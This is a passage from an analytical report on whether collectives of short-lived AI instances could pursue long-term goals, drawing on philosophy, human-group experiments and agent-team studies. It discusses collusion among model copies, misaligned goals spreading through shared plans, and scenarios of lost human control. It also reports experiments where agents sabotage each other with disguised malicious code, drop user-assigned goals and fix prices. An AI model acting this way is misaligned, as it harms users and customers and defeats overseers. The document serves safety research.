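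The many-instances reply also depends on whether planning splits into short tasks without much loss, but here each side's position has the opposite implication for safety. Drexler wanted to show that bounded systems could do everything useful, which would make dangerous agents unnecessary. If he is right that planning splits this way, short-lived instances can also carry out a long-term plan, including a bad one. If Ngo is right that it doesn't split well, collectives of short-lived instances will be poor at long-term goals, and the danger won't arise until there is a coordinator with a long horizon of its own. The million-step Hanoi run doesn't settle this, because the researchers supplied the strategy.

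In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues against an older proposal to build AI that only gives advice and leaves every action to people. He argues that competition will push the people out. If a human accounts for half of a trading system's decision time, making the software infinitely fast only doubles the system's speed. The human's contribution to the quality of decisions also shrinks. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, strong players at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games.

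Drexler expects this for tactical decisions but not for strategic ones, where speed matters less, the stakes are higher and people can evaluate the advice before acting on it. Ngo thinks this protection will gradually disappear. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, the firm has no reason to keep paying one, and somebody may give the system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

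Branwen also argues that agents learn better than passive tools because they can choose what to look at, which data to train on and how long to think. This is a good argument for agency, but most of his examples last seconds or hours. A network that decides which part of an image to re-examine is an agent in his sense, even though it has no long-term goal. His argument therefore supports removing people from the loop much more strongly than giving any one system a long-term goal. Present practice partly fits both writers, since companies build AI agents that act without approval at each step but mostly give them tasks that end.

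### When copies share a goal

Drexler's picture is out of date on one point. He expected many different systems, each focused on its own task, but shortly after his report came out, developers began building different services on a single general model. The translator, the programmer and the critic may now be copies of the same model with different instructions.

This weakens Drexler's argument that AI systems are unlikely to conspire. He lists conditions that make collusion easier, and whose opposites make it harder: the actors are few and similar, the plan survives a few defectors, everyone can observe everyone else's repeated actions, and everyone knows these conditions hold. If there are a thousand copies of one model, their number should make collusion harder, but they are about as similar as actors can be. If they share a message board, they can also observe each other. Drexler recommends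 diverse critics, any one of which could expose a deception, but copies of the same model provide little diversity.

A supervisor who sees ten copies approve a change may also mistake agreement that comes from a shared goal for independent confirmation. The research organisation Gradient Institute warns that shared mistakes can be misread in a similar way.

Even so, copies with the same weights don't necessarily have the same goal, because a goal can refer to the copy that has it. Suppose that training has left a model with the goal of getting its own run to pass. Ten copies would all state the goal as "my run passes", but "my" refers to a different run for each. If the grader passes only the best of the ten, they are rivals. If it passes every run above a fixed score, their goals don't conflict, and they may well exchange hints about how the scoring works. They are then cooperating as separate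 parties, and each has reason to stop when cooperation no longer helps its own run.

Copies that share a goal about the world want the same outcome. If each copy wants the accounting program to work, it doesn't matter to any of them which one fixes the last fault. A copy that is about to shut down will leave the best notes it can, because the work will go on without it. A copy that only wants its own run to pass has no reason to leave good notes, unless their quality counts toward its score. This difference affects how to interpret the motives that investigators recorded in July 2026, since agents of both kinds might share a message board for an afternoon.

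Copies of a model can also share some goals that mention the self, depending on what the self is. Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks growing from one root system, is thousands of individuals if we count trunks and one if we count root systems. "I want to continue" could likewise refer to one run, to the weights, or to a character that the model plays in many conversations. If it refers to the run, copies may compete for computing time. If it refers to the weights, they all share the same goal, and one run can end without setting it back.

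The goal also has to reach beyond the run. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith uses "episode" for the span of time over which training directly pushes a model to get good results. A model that cares only about its reward within the episode may cheat on a test, but only a goal beyond the episode gives it a reason to accept a worse score now for something later. Carlsmith treats this as a question about single models. For a collective, a goal beyond the episode is useful only if later copies want the same thing. Copies that all want a program to compile today share a goal, but it ends too soon. If each copy instead wants its own run never to end, the goal reaches far enough but puts the copies in conflict.

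Shared weights do not guarantee a shared or lasting goal. Weights fix how a model responds to text, but instances read different text. A copy instructed to find security flaws and a copy instructed to write marketing emails may not have the same goal in any useful sense. Developers also replace their models every few months, and a goal held in the old weights is then lost unless the next model acquires it in training or earlier instances have written it down.

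### A written plan that newcomers follow

A collective whose goal is written in a document can keep pursuing it after the model changes. Each new instance reads what the project is for, what its own role is and what others have decided, and then does the next piece. Willingness to follow instructions, which developers already train for, is enough for this, even if the instance doesn't want the outcome.

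Human institutions also write down their goals, but AI instances can copy a text perfectly. This helps only if they don't reword it. If each generation rewrites the plan in its own words and has a 99 percent chance of keeping the goal intact, the goal has only about a 37 percent chance of remaining intact after a hundred rewrites. Storing the goal in a file that no instance can edit avoids this problem.

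The same permanence makes a shared record dangerous in a way that voting isn't. A misaligned tendency that appears in one run in a thousand will almost never win a vote, but a single run can write an instruction into the plan. Over a thousand independent runs, the chance that at least one has the tendency is about 63 percent. If nobody checks edits, the other instances may then follow an instruction they would never have written. Newcomers could notice the instruction and refuse it, but they are much less likely to do so if it looks like a routine technical decision than if it declares its intent.

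The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group is an agent in its own right only if it forms judgments and aims as a group and acts on them, which requires an organisational structure. *Collective Wisdom*, an essay on how groups combine their judgments, cites expert panels and courts with several judges as groups that have procedures for making joint judgments. A random crowd of pedestrians has no such procedures. A thousand instances working through separate math problems are like the crowd, while instances that record joint decisions and treat them as binding are more like the court.

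List and Pettit's central argument is that a group like this can't simply copy its members' opinions. Suppose three instances are reviewing a slow accounting program whose logs let people see what the instances do. They agree to turn logging off if and only if it causes the slowdown and no rule requires it.

| | Does logging cause the slowdown? | Is there no rule requiring it? | Should we turn it off? |
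|---|---|---|---|
| Instance A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instance B | Yes | No | No |
| Instance C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority views are inconsistent even though each instance's own views are consistent. If the collective votes on the conclusion, it leaves logging on, which contradicts the majority's views on the premises. If it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, it turns logging off, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma.

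A group that votes on three premises separately can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) retells Pettit's example of three employees who vote on a pay sacrifice. Each criterion for the sacrifice has majority support, yet all three employees would reject the proposal because each thinks a different criterion fails.

Adding members can make the problem worse. Suppose each instance has an independent 65 percent chance of accepting each of two premises. Three instances would face the dilemma about 13 percent of the time, and 101 instances about 94 percent of the time. In the larger group, a majority almost always accepts each premise, but on average only 42 percent of the instances accept both. Copies that read the same evidence would agree much more often, so the dilemma is more likely when instances have seen different parts of a project,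 as is normal when a task is divided.

Better voting rules don't remove this problem. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) discusses the two philosophers' earlier proof that no procedure meeting a few modest conditions can guarantee consistent group judgments. The procedure must work for any combination of consistent individual views, give all members equal weight and treat all propositions alike. A group that wants to be consistent must relax one of these conditions. For example, a group that votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from them no longer treats all propositions alike.

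In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit asks whether people who deliberate together should each vote on the conclusion or should vote on the premises and accept whatever follows. The question is pressing for a group that keeps records. One set of instances may establish in March that logging causes the slowdown, and another may establish in June that no rule requires it. If most of the instances working in September would reject the conclusion that follows, they must either accept it anyway or reopen an earlier decision. A collective that always follows its present majority will sooner or later contradict itself, so one that keeps to the same course for years must sometimes overrule its current members.

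If a developer asked instances A, B and C whether to turn logging off, two of them would say no, but the collective might turn it off anyway. Interviews with members are therefore a poor guide to what a collective will do, and a developer also needs to test the procedure that combines their answers. However, the dilemma doesn't explain how a collective would come to have a harmful goal. That would require many decisions to go wrong in the same direction, and turning off logging is only one. Nothing in List and Pettit's argument makes such a pattern likely unless the premises or the plan already favor it.

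List (2021) compares group agents with AI systems. Both are non-human, goal-directed agents that can change the social world, and he tentatively argues that both could, under certain conditions, bear responsibility for what they do. A collective of AI instances would be both a group agent and an AI system. If it did harm under a plan that no member chose, blaming a member would make little sense, and List's question of who should answer for the harm would be practical.

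Other philosophers doubt that group agents exist. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's view with the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, which starts from individuals who synchronise their intentions. The four tests of long-term pursuit don't depend on who is right, because a collective that passes them can do the same damage whether or not it is an agent.

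### Outcomes that nobody aims at

In the last arrangement, instances, or the firms that run them, respond to incentives and together produce a result that none of them planned or chose. Drexler describes a mild version. AI systems that provide valuable services keep running, and competition between developers produces better ones, so the economy as a whole moves toward more resources and more intelligence. He calls such tendencies tropisms, after the way plants grow toward light, and warns against treating them as the will of a single agent.

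Andrew Critch describes a much worse version in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. The example shows that the walkers' roles are interchangeable, but not that the goal is missing, because they all want to go to the restaurant.

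In Critch's main story, the collective comes closer to having no goal. Companies adopt AI tools that automate management, and those that don't adopt them fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mostly with each other, faster than governments can follow. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on these companies too much to stop them, and production eventually uses up things people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water. In one variant, AI replaces the engineers before the managers, and in another, the banks automate to keep up instead of losing their business to digital currencies. The ending stays the same because competition rewards faster production no matter who does the producing.

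Critch therefore thinks that making individual systems safe is necessary but not enough. If one company slows down to be careful, another takes its customers. People would also have to reduce the competitive pressure or change how the companies interact.

Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* also describes a slow loss of control. Machine learning is better at optimizing what people can measure, such as the number of reported crimes, than what they want, such as less crime. As AI systems take over more decisions, this gap widens. Each system does well by its own measure, but people gradually lose the ability to steer the whole. Christiano also describes a more sudden failure, in which training produces systems that seek influence for themselves. In that case, some members of the collective do hold a misaligned goal.

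A good objection to Critch's story is that if every company's AI really served its shareholders, the companies would still automate and trade at high speed, but their AIs would have no reason to destroy the farmland and water that the shareholders need. So either the companies' systems pursue something their owners would reject, or the owners are like fishing crews who empty a sea that all of them want to keep full. Critch's story contains some of each, since he describes the companies' true objectives as opaque products of training. It is therefore a case of harm without a misaligned goal only to the extent that the owners are like the fishing crews. People have sometimes solved such problems with quotas and treaties, and capable AI advisers that served them might make agreement easier.

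The stories by Critch and Christiano are arguments about what could happen, not backed by measurements. But the mechanism is familiar, and it could also operate inside a single collective. Suppose instances copy the working notes of earlier runs that scored well. Notes that raise scores will spread, whether they contain better methods or ways to fool the checker. After a few hundred runs, the shared record could be full of ways to fool the checker, even though no instance set out to collect them.

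A process of this kind keeps its direction, builds on earlier results and survives the loss of any member, but it lacks foresight. Competition removes a company that loses money for ten years, even if it would have recovered all its losses in the eleventh, and copying notes by score removes a note that lowers today's result. Incentives alone could therefore erode human control, but they are unlikely to produce a deception in which members sacrifice something now for a gain years later. For that, members would need to learn the purpose of the sacrifice from someone or from a document.

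## Human groups that outlast their members

A group can keep a purpose only if newcomers adopt it from existing members. Social psychologists have tested how well this works by teaching small groups something odd and then replacing the members one at a time.

### A false belief handed down

In 1961 the psychologists Jacobs and Campbell used a visual illusion for such a test. A fixed point of light in a completely dark room seems to move, and people disagree about how far. MacNeil and Sherif's *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (1976) reports that people in this laboratory who judged the light without outside influence settled on about 4 inches. Jacobs and Campbell then formed groups of two to four in which one to three members secretly worked for them and reported 15 to 16 inches. After each round of judgments, called a generation, an ordinary participant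 replaced one of these planted members. Once the planted members were all gone, new participants replaced the earlier ordinary ones in the same way.

The newcomers at first went along with the exaggeration, and traces of it lasted for several generations after the last planted member had left. But estimates fell sharply toward 4 inches in every version of the experiment. Jacobs and Campbell had expected that the strongest version might create a lasting tradition, yet the number of planted members made little clear difference. They attributed the decay partly to what the newcomers saw for themselves. Each newcomer reported a little less than the older members had, and the next one started from that lower estimate.

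MacNeil and Sherif thought the range of 15 to 16 inches made the test unfair, because it was far from what people saw and implausibly narrow, when ordinary judgments of the light spread over about 7 inches. They repeated the experiment in a larger room, with groups of four and taught ranges 7 inches wide, one centered on 12 inches and the other on 18.

| Generation after the last planted member left | 12-inch norm: median estimate | Estimates still in the taught range | 18-inch norm: median estimate | Estimates still in the taught range |
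|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11.2 inches | 91% | 16.5 inches | 63% |
| Fourth | 9.5 inches | 72% | 7.7 inches | 5% |
| Eighth | 7.5 inches | 27% | 6.0 inches | 2% |

Groups with no planted members soon settled at about 4.5 inches and stayed close to it. The exaggeration above that level halved about every six generations in the 12-inch groups and every two to three in the 18-inch groups. These rates are rough because there were only two groups of each kind.

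A long chain of AI instances would have to preserve what it was taught far better than the laboratory groups did. If thirty years of one person's work takes some 1,500 instances in sequence, half of a taught exaggeration would survive only if each newcomer removed no more than about 0.05 percent of what remained. The laboratory groups also had an overlap that such a chain lacks, since three of the four members in any generation had been there for the one before.

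The experiment was a hard test in other ways, though, because the participants could see for themselves that the norm was wrong and had no stake in it. MacNeil and Sherif point out that political and religious attitudes can last for generations after they have stopped fitting people's circumstances.

The groups also drifted toward what the newcomers would have said on their own, rather than at random. If AI collectives behave the same way, instances will gradually abandon a goal in the shared record when their training inclines them against it. This would protect people if somebody had slipped a harmful goal into a plan that otherwise well-behaved instances were following. But it would put people at risk if the instances shared a harmful tendency and the record contained the developers' instructions.

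### Habits that newcomers keep

Some arbitrary habits do last. In an experiment by Weick and Gilfillan (1971), groups of three played a number game. The experimenter named a target, and each player, without talking to the others, offered a number from 0 to 10 so that the three numbers would add up to the target. At least 25 procedures would work. The experimenters taught some groups an easy procedure and others a complicated one, and gave each newcomer the same instructions as the rest of the group. By the fourth generation, the groups with complicated procedures had switched to easier ones. The groups with easy procedures kept them for all 11 generations, although other procedures were just as easy.

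The likely reason is that nobody gained by leaving an easy procedure, and a player who changed alone would spoil the total for all three. A complicated procedure required effort from everyone in every round. So an arbitrary arrangement can survive if it works and newcomers have no reason to prefer another. In an AI collective, this could apply to a way of naming files, or to a harmful step in a plan if following it were as easy as ignoring it and the instances had no objection.

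MacNeil and Sherif give two examples from outside the laboratory. Before the Second World War, enlisted men in the US Army addressed officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"). Old soldiers taught the custom to the first conscripts with some success, but a year into the war only a few old-timers still used it. English spelling, however, which Norman French scribes did much to complicate, has lasted for centuries despite its awkwardness. One difference is that anyone can look up a spelling in a dictionary, while the army custom depended on old soldiers whom the newcomers soon outnumbered.

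### How organisations remember

Firms have more to pass on than a habit, and most of it is unwritten. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Nelson and Winter argue that a firm stores its working knowledge mainly in its routines, and that "organizations remember by doing". Each worker knows what to do when a particular message or part arrives. On an assembly line, for example, the worker at each station can do the next step and knows it is due when a half-built car arrives. Nobody needs to know anyone else's job or be able to describe the whole process, so a firm can carry out work too complex for any single engineer to direct.

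Files, manuals and message boards support this memory, but Nelson and Winter don't think they could replace it. Much skill is tacit, meaning that people who have it can't fully put it into words. To follow instructions, people also need to know the firm's own dialect, such as what "promptly" means there or where people usually keep a tool. For example, a hand signal for "down a little more" is useless unless the crane operator recognises it.

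An AI instance has a lot of general skill in its weights, some of it tacit, so it doesn't need a manual on how to program. But it starts without local knowledge, such as the terms a project uses, the reasons behind old decisions, and what others have tried and given up. Employees learn these things by doing the work, while a new instance depends on the shared record unless developers have trained the model on earlier work.

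Routines are also a poor guide to pursuing long-term goals in general. Nelson and Winter say that their account fits organisations that keep providing visibly the same goods or services, such as hand tools or lessons for second graders, better than it fits research laboratories and consulting firms. Pursuing a goal that requires replanning after failure is more like a laboratory's work. Routines can even prevent replanning. They involve an informal truce over who does what, so members may resist an obvious improvement if it seems to threaten someone's position. AI instances might resist such changes less if they have no careers to protect.

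Kathleen Carley's *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover* (1992) uses a computer simulation to study the effect of turnover. The simulated organisations face a stream of similar but not identical problems, each too complex for one person to have or understand all the information. Members base their decisions on their own experience, and some of them leave. Teams generally learned faster and better than hierarchies, but high turnover did less damage to hierarchies, particularly when the task couldn't be broken into parts. According to Carley, the effect of turnover depends on the memory held in individuals and in the advisory relationships between them.

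A collective of short-lived instances has about as much turnover as an organisation can have, so Carley's result gives some reason to expect that an orchestrator with subordinates would cope better than a flat group, especially with work that doesn't divide well, such as debugging. But the members in her simulation relied on their own experience, while AI instances can read a shared record of everyone's. Her result also depends on the simulation's assumptions, and real firms may behave differently.

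### Ten minutes each

The closest human test of very short-lived workers is a programming relay that Ought, a research organisation, ran from September to November 2018. Ought wanted to know whether people could solve hard problems in small, separate pieces, partly because AI systems might then do the same. *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) describes the design. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require mathematical insight and a working program. The first player read the problem, made notes in a shared document and wrote code in a shared editor. After ten minutes, a second player who had seen none of this took over. The relay ended when a player computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

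In total, 103 programmers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) gives slightly lower totals of 98 programmers and 47 hours, and reports 281 turns.

Solving four of the 40 problems is a poor result, but the players had little time. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The 281 turns averaged seven per problem, or 70 minutes, but 15 problems got only a handful of turns. Many problems therefore got no more time than one person would have needed, and players spent some of that time reading each other's notes. Skill also varied widely, and some players couldn't have solved the problems alone. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person, and they made no rigorous comparison.

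The longest chain gives better evidence of a real weakness in finding and undoing early mistakes. Forty-one players spent nearly seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. The chain kept its goal and built on earlier work through many complete changes of members, and it made substantial progress, but it never solved the problem. An early mistake in one line of code, which handled the first digit of a number wrongly, was still there when the last player finished. To find it, a player had to understand a complex problem and a sizeable program within ten minutes.

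Other chains went better. Players solved a problem called Prize Strings in three turns, each building quickly on the last. On another problem, players reached an answer after 13 turns that was wrong by only a hundred-millionth, but the problem still counted as unsolved.

One participant later recalled receiving a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the full ten minutes. The participant made the most progress when somebody had left a task that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

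Time spent catching up on notes leaves less of each turn for new work. If reading them takes six minutes of a ten-minute turn, an hour of new work takes 15 turns. If reading takes all ten minutes, no new work gets done. Notes also tend to grow, so a chain that starts well can stall later unless somebody shortens them.

Players found some remedies, such as restating the problem in simpler terms, writing tests for parts of the program, and listing tasks that were ready to do. Some labeled their notes so that others could see what to skip. However, Ought found that people usually needed several attempts before they learned to set up the next player's turn instead of making as much progress as possible in their own. An AI instance can't learn this from its own earlier turns, but a developer can put it in every instance's instructions.

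In a study that came up in the discussion of *Solving math problems by relay*, people passed on advice about using a tool. Passing on a theory of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse, possibly because they stopped experimenting too soon.

Splitting a task can make it take much longer, even when the pieces are meant to be separate. In another set of experiments, Ought had people answer reading comprehension questions by dividing them into sub-questions, usually with 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way.

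### Where employees and AI instances differ

Real organisations have advantages that neither Ought's players nor AI instances have. An employee who wrote a faulty program may still be there when it fails and can explain what it was supposed to do. Organisations can also hold employees to account. In one of Nelson and Winter's examples, banks have routine financial controls because more employees would otherwise steal, and the controls work partly because employees fear dismissal. Developers can reject an AI instance's work or retrain the model, but they can't deter an instance that will end within the hour by threatening it with dismissal or with being found out next month. A collective of instances therefore has to depend more on checking the work.

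Accountability also limits the harm that human organisations do. If a manager asks an employee to break the law, the employee may refuse for fear of prison, or tell a journalist. An AI instance might refuse because of its training, but it has no fear of prison.

In other respects, AI instances have the advantage. Copies of one model have the same skills, so an orchestrator doesn't face the wide differences in ability that caused problems in the relay. Instances are also cheap enough to run that several can do the same piece and compare results. An instance that can do a week of human work would do only about a fiftieth of a year-long project, a much smaller share than a relay player had of a puzzle. But it can read ten pages in seconds, so it spends far less of its run catching up and has most of it left for new work.

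Instances can also copy records exactly, but this would not have helped with Pandigital Step Numbers. The players already passed on their code exactly, including the faulty line. Forty-one different people failed to fix that line, and forty-one copies of one model might be even less likely to fix it if the model tends to make that mistake.

### A goal that lasts for millions of years

More advanced AI might make much more stable institutions possible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that people could then build institutions that would competently pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, not that anyone is likely to do it.

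A human institution depends on successors whose values differ from the founders'. An AI institution could store a goal, or a whole AI mind that understands it, in many places and use digital error correction to keep every copy exact. The AI systems doing the work might still change their values as they learn. For important decisions, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind and tell it only what it needed to know, or brief several copies differently and have them discuss the answer. It could also reset the AI systems doing ordinary work often, and use majority votes to remove drift that was effectively random.

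In this plan, a short working life is a safeguard, because a worker that the institution resets every day has little time to drift. But the worker also forgets what it learned, so for work that needs a lot of context, Finnveden and colleagues suggest letting it run for longer while other AI systems with less context supervise and retest it. They accept that these supervisors may not be able to judge every action correctly, but think they could prevent catastrophic ones.

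Exact copies alone would not have preserved the 18-inch norm. Each newcomer heard 90 estimates from the other three members in a single generation, and the group still moved away from the norm because its members saw something else. The institution Finnveden and colleagues describe is more like the groups without planted members, which kept their own norm through eight generations. Finnveden and colleagues suppose its builders can give AI systems the intended values, so that a reset brings a worker back to the goal. They suspect people could learn to do this with enough time and effort, but leave open whether people will.

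A misaligned goal in the weights would get the same protection without anyone planning it, because every new instance would bring it back. A goal that existed only in the shared record would be more like the 18-inch norm, unless the instances followed written plans even when they were inclined to do something else. A goal in the weights is protected only while the model stays in use. An institution could keep its goal by continuing to use the old model, but a collective that its developers never intended could do so only if it controlled a copy of the weights and the computers to run it.

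## Controlled comparisons of agent teams and single agents

Human groups are only a rough guide to how copies of an AI model would work together. Researchers can test how well the copies work together directly, by giving the same task to one agent and to a team built on the same model and comparing the results.

### One budget, five arrangements

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task type and way of organising the agents. They used nine models, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and tried to give every arrangement the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

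The comparison included a single agent and four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralized team, the agents debate as equals. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the workers message each other.

| Kind of task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
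|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralized) | 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 32% | 35% (decentralized) | 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% (decentralized) | 56% (independent) |
| Fixing software faults | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| Command-line work | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralized) |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

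Financial analysis divides well among agents. One agent can read a company's regulatory filings while a second follows the news and a third looks at its operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. Crafting in Minecraft, by contrast, is a short chain of steps that depend on each other. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three separate agents, although only the crafting agent was needed, and used much of its budget on messages. Across all six kinds of task, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, with an average change of −0.3 percent.

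Kim and colleagues also propose that once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time, adding agents tends to hurt performance. The table fits this threshold only loosely. Single agents did badly at web research and command-line work too, yet teams hardly improved on them. The statistical support is also weaker than the paper claims. When the analysis accounts for all the data coming from six kinds of task, the term that represents the threshold is no longer reliable. The analysis then supports only the unsurprising finding that teams do better on tasks where single agents do better. Whether a team helps seems to depend more on how well the task divides than on how hard it is for one agent.

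The budget averaged only about 4,800 tokens per trial. Four agents splitting that equally would each have 1,200 tokens, or about two pages of text, for both the work and the messages, so some of the losses may come from agents having too few tokens. It's also unclear how equal the budgets were. The paper reports that centralized teams had almost the same success rate as single agents but less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which is possible with equal budgets only if the budget and the efficiency figure count different tokens.

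*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) also found that, at equal budgets, single agents matched or beat teams from three model families on questions that require combining several facts. The paper explains this with the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. A message can't contain more information about the answer than its sender had, and it usually contains less, so every exchange between agents can lose information that a single agent would still have in its context.

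Equal-budget comparisons measure which arrangement is more efficient, but the many-instances reply requires only that a collective can get further than any single run. Kim's centralized teams took nearly four times as many turns as single agents, 27.7 against 7.2, for about the same success rate. Someone with a 2,000-hour project that no single agent could complete might gladly use four times as many turns. The Minecraft result is a more serious problem for the reply, because a larger budget doesn't make a chain of dependent steps easier to divide.

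### How mistakes spread

In the study, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers. Independent teams failed at 63 percent of tasks overall and single agents at 53 percent, so failure was about 1.2 times as common for independent teams. Centralized teams failed about as often as single agents. In the study's statistical model, error amplification had no reliable effect of its own on success.

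In the run records, teams with an orchestrator left out something they had already established in 8 percent of cases, compared with roughly 16 to 25 percent for single agents and 24 percent for independent teams. More communication did not always help, since coordination failures such as misread messages rose from 1.8 percent in centralized teams to 12.4 percent in hybrid ones.

The independent teams had no way to reject a bad answer, so their results are a poor guide to designs like the million-step Hanoi run, in which separate instances voted on every move.

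Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models on the web research task. In all three model families, centralized teams with strong workers did better than those with a strong orchestrator. This is mildly surprising if the planner is the part of a team that most needs to be coherent. But web research takes little planning, so the result might reverse on a project whose plan has to change every week.

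### Subordinates and peers

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with newer models, larger teams and longer runs. According to the company's Frontier Red Team, agents already work well together when one can treat another as a tool, sending it a clear request and getting back a result. They have trouble when they must treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

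In one experiment, 45 agents looked for security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. Each had its own virtual machine and the same instructions, and they shared a forum where they reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked alone on assigned parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million.

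The group found three times as many vulnerabilities per token, but about half of them were outside the core code, to which the lone agents were restricted. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability. They also found different vulnerabilities, with only 12 in common. The clearest benefit of the group was that its members chose where to search, built their own tools and specialised. Still, looking for vulnerabilities is close to working through a list, because an agent that misses one doesn't spoil the other agents' work.

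The red team then gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build an online text-based fantasy game, whose parts did depend on each other. All the games were bad. They didn't run at human speed, and players could hardly make sense of the interfaces. Neither telling the agents which teams to form nor appointing one agent as chief executive made much difference.

The models differed in how they worked together. In groups of 80, agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but most of these conflicted with other changes and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both edited files that others had written and got most of their changes accepted. A long project needs agents that can do both, because keeping to their own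 files stops working once someone has to fix a fault that spans several agents' files.

Another experiment tested whether a group can use what only one member knows. Groups of four copies of a model had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, while facts known to only one member favored the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups based on Mythos 5 did so about 85 percent of the time, and groups based on other models 17 to 36 percent. When a project is divided among many instances, each one often knows things that the others don't.

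Copies of a model also make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate code branches the same name. In another test, agents that shared a job queue of limited capacity all began polling it up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. The agents' identical behavior caused these problems directly, rather than just letting a wrong answer through a vote.

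### Copies with different goals

Two of Anthropic's experiments bear on whether the members of a collective must share a goal. In the first, three instances of the same model each had instructions to move the same program to a different programming language, and none knew about the others. They soon took each other for saboteurs. Over four hours they disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing rival processes and disguised malicious code as another agent's. The instances had the same weights but different goals, because they took their goals from their instructions.

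These conflicts ended in a truce in 98 percent of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, but in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 they ended by force or never ended. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up the goal their users had assigned. Agents that can make peace this way are safer in one respect, but together they may settle on a goal that no user chose.

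The second experiment was a pricing game for three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they didn't, they watched the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny. Their interests coincided, which was enough for them to coordinate and raise prices for customers.

### What has changed since 2025

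The standard list of ways agent teams fail comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They had noticed that teams often did little better than single agents on popular benchmarks. They identified 14 types of failure, in three groups, from more than 1,600 records of runs in seven software frameworks. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), which uses the list, explains the groups with examples. The first group comes from the system's design, such as agents that disregard their role or have no rule for when to stop. The second arises between agents, such as when one ignores what another has told it. The third consists of failures to check the work properly.

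Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), predicted that better models would not be enough to fix all of these problems, because even organisations of sophisticated people can fail if their structure is flawed. The results since then are mixed. In Anthropic's game experiment, newer models got far more of their changes accepted under the same instructions, while changing the group's structure hardly mattered, which counts against the prediction. But most of the newer models still failed to use facts that only one member knew. Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't follow naturally from greater intelligence, although Mythos 5 did much better than the other models both at using such facts and with the truces.

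The list also needs updating. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers had reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and found that 63 percent fit none of the original 14 types. This is partly because developers report what goes wrong while they build and maintain a system, whereas Cemri and colleagues studied how agents behaved during a run. The older list still makes finer distinctions among failures that occur between agents.

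### A market in place of an orchestrator

An orchestrator has to understand enough of the project to assign the work. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) tried using an auction instead. Their agents are copies of one model with different instructions, such as planning a solution or checking it, and each has an account of virtual money. At every step, the agents whose instructions fit the situation bid, and the highest bidder acts. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward its action earns.

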